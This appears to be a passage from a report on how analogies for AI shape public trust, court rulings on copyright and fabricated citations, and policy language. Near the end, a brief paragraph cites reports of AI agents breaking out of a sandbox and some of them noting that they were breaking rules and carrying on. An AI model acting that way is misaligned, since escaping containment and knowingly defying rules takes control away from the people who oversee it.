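The two mechanical videos also had effects that critics of human-like language would not expect. People who watched the tool video rated their trust in a model's output at 4.77, compared with 4.31 for those who watched the companion video. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing (4.98 compared with 4.48). Perhaps people expect a tool to work but know that a companion can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues had recommended calling AI a tool rather than a genie or a god, partly to avoid unwarranted trust. The trust ratings are a reason to doubt that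 the word "tool" would prevent such trust.

Viewers of the companion video heard an analogy, but they also heard a claim that models could be social partners. Those who then rated models as more human-like may simply have believed or repeated that claim. To test whether wording alone matters, researchers have to change the wording and keep the content the same.

### Changing only the wording

For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Emily Bender, a co-author of the parrot paper, invented 16 products. These formed eight pairs of the same kind, such as two programs for legal advice. The researchers wrote two short descriptions of each product. One described the product in human terms, for example by saying that it knows or decides something, and the other avoided such terms.

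In two studies with 954 people in total, participants compared pairs of products, one described in human-like words and the other in plain words, assigned at random. When asked which product they would trust more for their own use, participants chose the human-like version in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51.0 per cent, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the wording made no difference. When asked which product was likely to give its users better results, they chose the human-like version 50.9 per cent of the time.

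If we treat every choice as independent, the margin of error on the first figure is about 1.4 percentage points, so the wording could have shifted choices by two or three points but not by ten.

People showed a statistically significant preference in five of the 32 comparisons (eight pairs, two questions and two studies), when chance alone would produce one or two. They favoured human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both studies when choosing for themselves, and plain descriptions of drones in the first study only. For the legal programs, they preferred the plain description of Judy but the human-like description of JurisDecide. People may find a human name and human-like verbs too much together, but that is a guess based on a single pair of products.

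Participants' comments suggest why the wording mattered so little. Many disliked both products and picked the one that could do less damage. One wrote that they would trust AI more with transporting goods than with transporting people. A weakness of this format is that participants had to choose one of the two products, so they couldn't report that the description made them distrust both.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts and a wider range of questions. Between January and May 2026, Americans recruited online read seven or eight pages taken from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which choose what a site like Netflix shows its users. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions. These are some of the changes:

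| Human-like version | Plain version |
| --- | --- |
| "how they think and make the decisions they do" | "the mechanisms behind them" |
| "behave in ways" | "exhibit patterns" |
| "smart engines" | "complex sets of algorithms" |

A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, which the researchers called the Doomsday texts. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and the analysis covered the 815 people who passed a comprehension test.

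An ordinary significance test can't show that a treatment has no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Researchers usually treat a factor below about 3 as inconclusive.

Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers and whether it is good for society. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the remaining outcome, whether people thought AI would match human teachers, but one weak result among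 13 outcomes isn't surprising.

The edits to the articles about recommendation systems also changed who was described as influencing what people buy, from the systems themselves in the human-like version to companies using the systems in the plain version. The evidence favoured no effect on how much readers blamed developers or the AI itself, although this edit should have made readers hold the companies responsible if naming them has that effect.

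After reading the Doomsday texts, people saw AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor above 147,000) and were less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The second result is less secure because the questions about testing before and after reading were different. The texts did not change how much responsibility readers assigned to users or developers, or their overall view of whether AI will replace workers.

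Hou and colleagues also had people describe a conversation with a chatbot in their own words, to test whether people pick up human-like language from what they read. They report "strong" evidence that such language increased after the Doomsday texts, with a Bayes factor of 2.7. Yet in another comparison, they describe the evidence for the opposite conclusion as "weak", with a Bayes factor of 2.9. Both results are best regarded as inconclusive.

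Together with the videos, these studies suggest that people respond much more to what a text claims about AI than to verbs such as "thinks". An essay arguing that a chatbot is a companion can change readers' beliefs a little, but reading an otherwise neutral article that uses such verbs probably won't, at least not in one sitting. None of the experiments tested the effect of reading and hearing these words every day for years, which is what worries critics most.

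These studies also didn't test most of the analogies in this report. None compared readers who had learned that a model is like a blurry JPEG with readers who had learned that it is like an actor or a ghost. Those analogies describe how a model works, so they might affect beliefs more than a change of verb does. In Gentner and Gentner's study, students gave different answers about electrical circuits depending on which analogy they had learned. Researchers could similarly teach people different analogies for a chatbot and ask them to predict which mistakes it will make.

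### What people do

The first experiment to measure more than people's beliefs is now mainly of historical interest. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 260 people planned a trip with what they thought was a chatbot. A person was actually typing the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the chatbot to each participant. The descriptions compared the chatbot to people who differed in warmth and competence, such as a toddler (warm but not very competent) or a shrewd executive (competent but cold).

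Two older theories make opposite predictions about how a flattering description affects people's opinion of a chatbot. Assimilation theory predicts that it improves their opinion, because people see what they expect to see. In contrast theory, people compare what they get with what they expected, so a flattering description should lead to disappointment. The results partly supported both theories. People found the chatbot easier to use and were more willing to use it again when the description suggested low competence, as contrast theory predicts. When it suggested warmth, they talked to the chatbot for longer and were more willing to cooperate with it, as assimilation theory predicts.

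In a further study, people were more interested in trying a chatbot whose description suggested high competence. This is a problem for companies, because a description that attracts customers may also lead to their disappointment. Khadpe and colleagues point to two Microsoft chatbots built on the same technology. Microsoft presented Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear", and it gained millions of users. It presented Tay as an "AI that's got no chill", and withdrew it after users provoked it into offensive replies. The researchers accept that the descriptions can't explain all of this difference.

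Most of these results are opinions people gave after a short conversation, and the only behaviour measured was the length of the conversation. The effect of competence may be different now. In 2020 users expected too much of chatbots, but someone who has since heard that a model is just autocomplete may be surprised by how much it can do.

Chen and colleagues tested behaviour more directly in their August 2025 experiment. After watching one of the videos or none, people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned. The researchers counted how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

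| Video | Agreed with Theta |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. People who had seen models presented as companions relied on Theta about as much as everyone else. In the earlier experiment, the tool video produced the highest stated trust, but here its viewers agreed with Theta slightly less often than the other groups did.

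The consistency of Theta's answers mattered far more. People agreed with 85 per cent of the consistent answers and 62 per cent of the self-contradictory ones. The machine video's one effect was to widen this gap. People who had watched it agreed with 87 per cent of the consistent answers and 57 per cent of the contradictory ones, so they may have read more critically. This result would be useful to teachers if other researchers can repeat it. But half of the contradictory answers reached the right conclusion, so rejecting more of them doesn't necessarily make people more accurate.

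Using Theta also weakened some of the beliefs the videos had encouraged. Among people who had watched the companion video, the average rating of a model's cognitive abilities was 5.83 for those who hadn't used Theta and 5.41 for those who had. The tool group showed a similar drop. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may therefore be less open to a new analogy than a beginner, although a better model than Theta might strengthen their beliefs instead.

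All of this behaviour took place in one short session with nothing at stake. None of the experiments tested whether an analogy affects how people take medical advice from a chatbot, how attached they become to one, or how closely they supervise an agent. The participants were members of the public, not the judges and legislators who use the same analogies to decide cases and write laws.

### Replacing human-like words

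Some critics want to stop describing AI in human terms. In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced that she would no longer use "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "machine learning", saying they lead the public to overestimate the technology. In February 2026 Inie, Bender and Peter Zukerman published *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* in the journal First Monday. In its subtitle, they call for replacing "wishful mnemonics" with accurate names.

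The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" in 1976 for the habit of naming part of a program after the ability its author hopes it will have. He suggested that a programmer who had called a routine "UNDERSTAND" rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone could still tell that it understood something.

In their 2024 experiment, Inie and colleagues identified four kinds of words to watch for: words that describe thought ("know", "believe"), independent action ("choose") or communication ("tell"), and words borrowed from biology ("neural net"). They replace "AI" with "probabilistic automation", and Bender has also used "synthetic media generating machines". They think discussions become clearer when people talk about automating a particular task.

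The experiments give little support to the idea that such substitutes will quickly reduce trust or hype, and Inie and Bender's own study is part of the evidence against it. A gradual effect remains possible, and even a small one could matter if millions of people read the same words, but supporters of the proposal still need to demonstrate it.

The proposal can also be justified without any effect on readers, because a false description is worth correcting even if it misleads nobody. "The algorithm rejected your application" is a poor sentence when a company chose the algorithm, set the threshold and could have changed the decision. Naming the company gives applicants more information, because they learn whom to complain to.

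That argument applies only where the human-like word is wrong, and the plain word may be no more accurate. Anthropic's researchers found the pattern for "fight" active before Claude had written the line that ended with it, and "planned" describes this better than "exhibited a pattern" does. Lin argues more generally that mechanical phrases mislead too. Someone who believes a model is just autocomplete will underestimate what it can do with tools and may therefore overlook the risks. For example, an engineer who thinks of an agent as a text generator has less reason to check what it can delete.

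Plain wording may also be harder to follow. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, 38 of the 200 people who read the plain articles about language models failed the comprehension test, compared with 25 of the 200 who read the human-like version. This difference could be due to chance, and there was no difference for articles about recommendation systems.

Even small words carry assumptions. Freire and colleagues point out that "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes ChatGPT grammatically a speaker. They recommend describing systems by their organisation and the specific capacities they have demonstrated. This takes more work than following a list of banned words, because writers have to find out whether a model does something that deserves to be called "planning" or "remembering". But it also lets them change their answer when the technology changes.

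### People as language models

People can also describe the human mind by analogy with language models. Someone who can't recall a colleague's name might joke that her context window is full, or call a wrong memory a hallucination. People have long described the mind in terms of the technology of their day, from hydraulic and mechanical devices to computers. In 1948 the psychologist R. H. Waters named the habit of interpreting human behaviour in terms of machines "mechanomorphism", and called it "a new term for an old mode of thought". Freire and colleagues argue that people who attribute human qualities to machines may begin to think of humans as machines too.

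*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) defines its title term as the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model (LLM). Capraro thinks this belief could spread in two ways. People may notice that models and humans produce similar sentences, and conclude that similar processes produced them. That doesn't follow, because very different mechanisms can produce the same output. People may also start describing themselves with words such as "prompt" and "training data" because they hear them everywhere.

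Capraro worries that an employer who sees staff as producers of text may find them easier to replace. A doctor may pay too much attention to what patients say and too little to how they look, and so miss that an articulate patient is getting worse. People who see their actions as only outputs of earlier inputs may feel less need to explain or apologise for them.

In May 2026, Capraro wrote that there was no direct evidence of how many people believe human minds work like language models, or of what effects that belief has. He describes its consequences as hypotheses. No questionnaire existed to measure the belief, so he proposes one that would ask whether people think speech is next-word prediction, creativity is recombination, self-knowledge is a story made up afterwards, and reasoning aims at sounding plausible.

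The questionnaire will be difficult to design because each of these ideas has respectable research behind it. For example, the probabilities that language models give to words partly predict how the human brain responds to language, and people often can't identify the real causes of their own judgements. Capraro accepts that some comparisons between people and models are legitimate, and objects only when people treat them as a complete account of the mind. The questionnaire would therefore have to distinguish a neuroscientist's cautious agreement from an overgeneralisation, even though both might lead people to choose the same answer.

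It is also unclear who would be most affected. Heavy users might be more likely to see themselves as language models, or they might know the models well enough to notice the differences. Researchers could start inexpensively by reversing Cheng and colleagues' survey and asking a new sample every month to complete the sentence "Thinking is like". A rise in answers about prompts and predicted words would show that the vocabulary was spreading, but testing whether the people using it treated anyone differently would take another experiment.

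## Analogies in courts and government

Judges and officials use many of the same analogies as the public, but judges have to publish their reasons, so anyone can check whether a ruling's conclusion still follows without the analogy. This check doesn't show for certain what persuaded the judge, because the analogy may have done so before the judge wrote down other grounds.

### A reader or a store of copies

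In copyright disputes, a language model can be compared to a reader who has learned from books or to a store of copies. The reader analogy favours AI companies, because nobody needs an author's permission to learn from a book, while the store analogy favours authors, because storing copies without permission is often illegal. In June 2025, two judges in the same federal court in California considered both analogies within two days of each other.

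Both cases concerned fair use, the American rule that lets people copy copyrighted works without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the work's market. Courts are more lenient when a use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new with a different purpose or character.

In the first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for copying their books to train the models behind Claude. Judge William Alsup's order is best known for comparing the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer". According to Alsup, the authors had likened training a model to teaching a person to read and write, and claimed a right to stop Anthropic from using their books this way. He replied that authors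 have no right to stop people from learning from their books. He wrote that making readers pay each time they remembered a book would be "unthinkable", and that someone who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not break the law. He found the training transformative and ruled that it was fair use.

Yet Alsup didn't reject the comparison of a model to a store of text. For the purposes of the ruling, he accepted the authors' claim that the trained models held "compressed" copies of their books and could have reproduced them almost word for word. Anthropic had asked him to decide the issue without a trial, so he had to view disputed facts in the authors' favor. He held that any copies inside the models served the same transformative purpose as the training.

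Alsup could accept both pictures because the authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users any infringing text. Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public, which he compared to Google Books' limits on how much of a book it displays. He wrote that infringing output would have made it a different case, so what Claude gave its users seems to have mattered more than the comparison with a reader. That comparison also has an obvious gap, because copyright law doesn't treat a person's memory of a novel as a copy, whereas a computer file can be one.

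The comparison to a reader did not excuse Anthropic's piracy, since readers also have to get their books lawfully. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on. Alsup ruled that this library was not fair use.

Another comparison, suggested by Anthropic's own lawyer, counted against the company here. The lawyer discussed someone who downloads a book to review it, and said a court should ask whether the person kept the copy afterwards or had a second purpose. In August, Alsup (2025) quoted this test when he refused to pause the case, and said his June order had applied it. By then he had also allowed the authors to sue on behalf of the owners of nearly 7 million works, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic agreed to settle in September, before a trial.

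### Teaching schoolchildren to write

The authors also argued that models trained on their books would flood the market with competing ones. Alsup assumed this was true, but compared their complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce "an explosion of competing works". He said that copyright law does not protect authors from competition.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this an "inapt analogy". A pupil who learns to write may eventually publish a few books, but one person with a language model can produce countless works with very little time or effort. He thought that Robert Caro's celebrated biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but that lesser-known ones would lose some of theirs, and that fewer people would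 then write biographies.

Schoolchildren and models can both use what they take from books to compete with the authors, but models can do so on a much larger scale. That difference matters only if the law counts this kind of competition as harm. The analogy makes the judges' disagreement on that point easy to see, but it can't resolve it. Alsup considers a book that copies nobody's expression lawful competition, however many such books there are. Chhabria thinks copyright exists to preserve the incentive to write, so enough competing books can defeat its purpose.

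Chhabria also considered the comparison between training and reading, which Alsup had used in Anthropic's favour. A group of law professors used it against Meta, arguing that if a model reads books as people do, then Meta used the books for their ordinary purpose and the use was not transformative. Chhabria disagreed for two reasons. A model learns statistical patterns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, which isn't how people read. Meta had also built a tool that any number of people could use to write, whereas a professor who copies a book for a student helps only that student. The scale of the technology therefore helped Meta on the first fair use factor, although Chhabria thought it would usually hurt AI companies on the fourth.

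Chhabria also didn't accept that learning statistical patterns makes copying harmless. Meta argued that it had taken only information such as word order and frequency, not the authors' creative expression. Chhabria answered that authors express themselves by choosing and ordering words. He contrasted the search function in Google Books, which would work just as well on books full of gibberish, with Meta's language model, Llama, which has to be trained on good writing to produce good writing.

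Meta still won. The 13 authors had hardly argued that Llama would flood the market, and they gave no evidence that it would. They argued instead that they had lost licence fees and that Llama could reproduce their books. Chhabria said the law didn't entitle them to those fees, and the evidence showed that even prompts designed to extract training text produced no more than 50 words from any of the books. (The amount Llama memorised varies greatly between books, as Cooper and colleagues found with Harry Potter and Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.) Chhabria stressed that his ruling applied only to these authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

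The judges disagreed about the schoolchildren analogy but reached the same result on training. In *Kadrey*, rejecting the analogy didn't change who won, because the authors lacked evidence. The analogy mattered more in *Bartz*, where Alsup offered little else in reply to the argument about a flood of books. Even there, his view that copyright law doesn't protect authors from competition doesn't depend on the analogy.

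Outside the court, people judged the analogy largely according to their interests. The Copyright Alliance calls it "absurd" in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*. The Authors Guild notes that AI companies often compare training to teaching people, and welcomes Chhabria's answer. Authors Alliance, in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), is more doubtful about his fear that AI output will flood the market, and argues that the evidence so far suggests AI mostly helps people to research and create. The Mass Law Blog sees the judges' disagreement as an early sign that higher courts will have to settle the matter.

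### Whether the model itself is a copy

Alsup could assume that a model contains copies because American law may excuse them. Other cases depend on whether the model contains copies, because if it doesn't, there is nothing to excuse. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* describes a "battle of analogies" in American lawsuits over image generators. Artists call these programs collage tools that paste together stored pictures. Others compare them to an art inspector who measures every picture in detail and keeps only the measurements.

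In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters sued over song lyrics. The Regional Court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, since ChatGPT would reproduce them in answer to simple prompts, and that this counted as copying.

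The London decision fits the inspector analogy and the Munich decision fits the store analogy, but the courts were also applying different laws to different models, and the Munich judges could see the lyrics in ChatGPT's output. Both courts could be right about the facts, because a model may memorise the lyrics of a hit song, which appear on many web pages, while keeping nothing recognisable of an ordinary stock photograph. Both were first-instance rulings, which higher courts can reconsider.

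### Word guessers and search engines

In December 2025 Judge F. Kay Behm, of the federal court for eastern Michigan, used Benjamin Riley's argument that language models emulate language and not thought. She used it in an order fining Michael Jarrus and his mother $300 each for a filing, written with ChatGPT, that cited real cases but misrepresented three of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) quotes her order at length. Another judge had already warned the two about AI, and their written objection to that warning still contained the phrase "Here's the revised Paragraph 2". The court had waived their fees because of their low income, but Behm noted that Jarrus was spending about $20 a month on ChatGPT.

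Behm's reasoning concerned Rule 11, which requires people to have proper grounds for what they tell a federal court. The rule allows reasonable arguments for extending the law, so a litigant who overstates what a case held might explain how its logic applies to a new situation. Behm wrote that a model that overstates a case has made no such argument and has only put together "a plausible-looking sentence". She quoted Riley in support.

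The quotation probably made no difference to the outcome. Four months before Riley's essay appeared, Behm (2025) had penalised lawyers for the same kind of mistake under the same rule in *Seither & Cherry Quad Cities, Inc. v. Oakland Automation, LLC*. In that ruling she called language models "word guessers" and cited an introduction by Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech. She ordered the lawyers to pay 1,485 dollars towards the other side's costs.

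Rule 11 requires lawyers to read the cases they cite, whether or not the model they used thinks. They can break the rule in good faith. A lawyer who signed a brief by a brilliant human assistant without checking it would also break it.

Behm's statement that chatbots "are not designed to answer questions factually" is also too simple. It is a fair summary of pretraining but leaves out later training that rewards correct answers. Her practical warning doesn't depend on it, though. She expected developers to make their tools cite real cases, and pointed out that the remaining mistakes would then be harder to notice. A judge who recognises a case's name may assume that the brief describes it correctly, but might check an unfamiliar one.

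The description has since spread to other rulings. *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025), an order issued the day before the Jarrus decision, quotes the July passage on what chatbots are not designed to do. Courts normally rely on one another for points of law, which stay valid until someone changes them, but a description of how a technology works can go out of date without anyone noticing, especially if each court takes it from the last.

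There is better evidence that an analogy affected a lawyer. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Fortune (2023) reports that he told the court he had taken ChatGPT for "a super search engine" and didn't know it could invent precedents. He had an obvious motive to make the mistake look innocent. But his explanation fits what he did, since search engines may return bad sources but don't normally make up court decisions.

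### Fifty-five analogies for policymakers

Officials writing new rules have more freedom than judges applying old ones, so an analogy could influence officials more. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collected 55 descriptions of AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorts them into five groups and lists what each description is likely to make officials notice. The table gives one example from each group.

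| What it describes | Example | What it draws attention to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What AI is | A black box | Decisions that nobody can explain or answer for |
| How AI works | A stochastic parrot | Bias, and mimicry without understanding |
| How people relate to AI | A mirror | Society's own biases and flaws |
| How people use AI | A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Rivalry between countries |
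| Side effects of AI | A pollutant | The energy that training uses |

Maas puts Chiang's blurry JPEG in the same row as the mirror, among the descriptions of how people relate to AI. In a copyright case, a compressed copy belongs with the descriptions of how AI works, because it implies that the model contains the books. Other entries, such as "autonomous system" and "software", are closer to technical categories than to analogies, so the total of 55 depends on a broad definition of analogy.

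According to Maas, analogies can affect policy at five stages. They influence what people invent, how academics study the results, which problems officials take up, how they debate those problems, and how legislators and courts respond. For the first stage, he cites research on electric cars. Calling them computers on wheels helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its electric model, the EV1. For the fourth, he points to early debates about nanotechnology, in which people compared it to asbestos and genetically modified crops.

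One of Maas's cases from internet policy is the word "cyberspace". The US military treated the internet as another domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas writes that this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's summary makes a weaker claim, that the word "helped justify" these changes. Officials who already wanted a new command would have looked for a way to justify it. Showing that the word mattered would require evidence that officials had considered another arrangement and changed their minds because they thought of the internet as a space.

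In the 2000s, American judges in censorship disputes tended to compare search engines to newspapers choosing what to print. Maas expects a similar argument over chatbots because of Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. If courts treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its developer may get some of this protection, but if they decide that the chatbot creates its own content, the developer could be liable for what it writes.

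The comparison could matter a great deal here because the law was written for websites, and someone has to decide which category a chatbot belongs in. The right category may also differ within a single reply. When a chatbot quotes a web page it has found, it works much like a search engine, but a summary in its own words is harder to attribute to anyone else. Maas was describing how courts might reason, not a case that a comparison had already settled.

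He also cites the 2011 experiment that described crime as either a beast or a virus, and notes that most readers of the virus version still preferred enforcement. Steen and colleagues couldn't reproduce the experiment's main result, so it is weak evidence that analogies influence policy.

Maas suggests that officials ask what a comparison leaves out, which others they could have used, and what each would imply for regulation, rather than search for one correct analogy. This is sensible advice however strongly analogies influence people. For example, officials who are considering product safety rules because they think of AI as a product can ask what those rules would miss. Maas mentions risks that arise while a company is developing a model, before there is a product to inspect.

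### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that people should call advanced AI "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes him as saying that whoever wins super intelligence "wins". The term is much older, and writers on AI risk have generally used it for a system that far outperforms people at almost everything.

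Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argues that the name "artificial intelligence" has always encouraged people to measure software against the human mind. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose the name in 1955 for a funding proposal, largely to set his project apart from cybernetics, then the leading approach. Because the name covers so many different systems, Sinha wants regulators to treat AI as a family of loosely similar technologies with no single essence. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has taken a similar approach to privacy.

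Sinha makes a similar complaint about reports of the attack on Hugging Face, which described "rogue agency" and agents breaking out of a sandbox. Such phrases can distract readers from the company that set up the test. But Sinha's preferred description of a language model, a "probabilistic text-prediction engine", would leave readers unable to understand the incident. They would not expect from it that hundreds of agents could divide up work, or that some would note that they were breaking the rules and carry on. An accurate report needs to cover both the company's decisions and the agents' behaviour.

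Sinha also claims that such terms "derail legal and policy frameworks". The renaming is too recent to test this, and the name's effect would be hard to isolate. Trump introduced the name as part of an argument that countries are in a race, so if governments now spend more on AI or regulate it less, the cause may be the argument rather than the name, which would fit the experiments on wording.

A name has a more direct effect once it appears in a law, because it determines whom the law covers. Maas warns that a legal definition can fail to serve the law's purpose. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, banned countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could send them through space without technically placing them in orbit. A law on "super intelligence" could leave a similar gap if it didn't define the term carefully. A company could advertise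 its model as superintelligent and then plausibly tell a regulator that it still makes too many mistakes to qualify.
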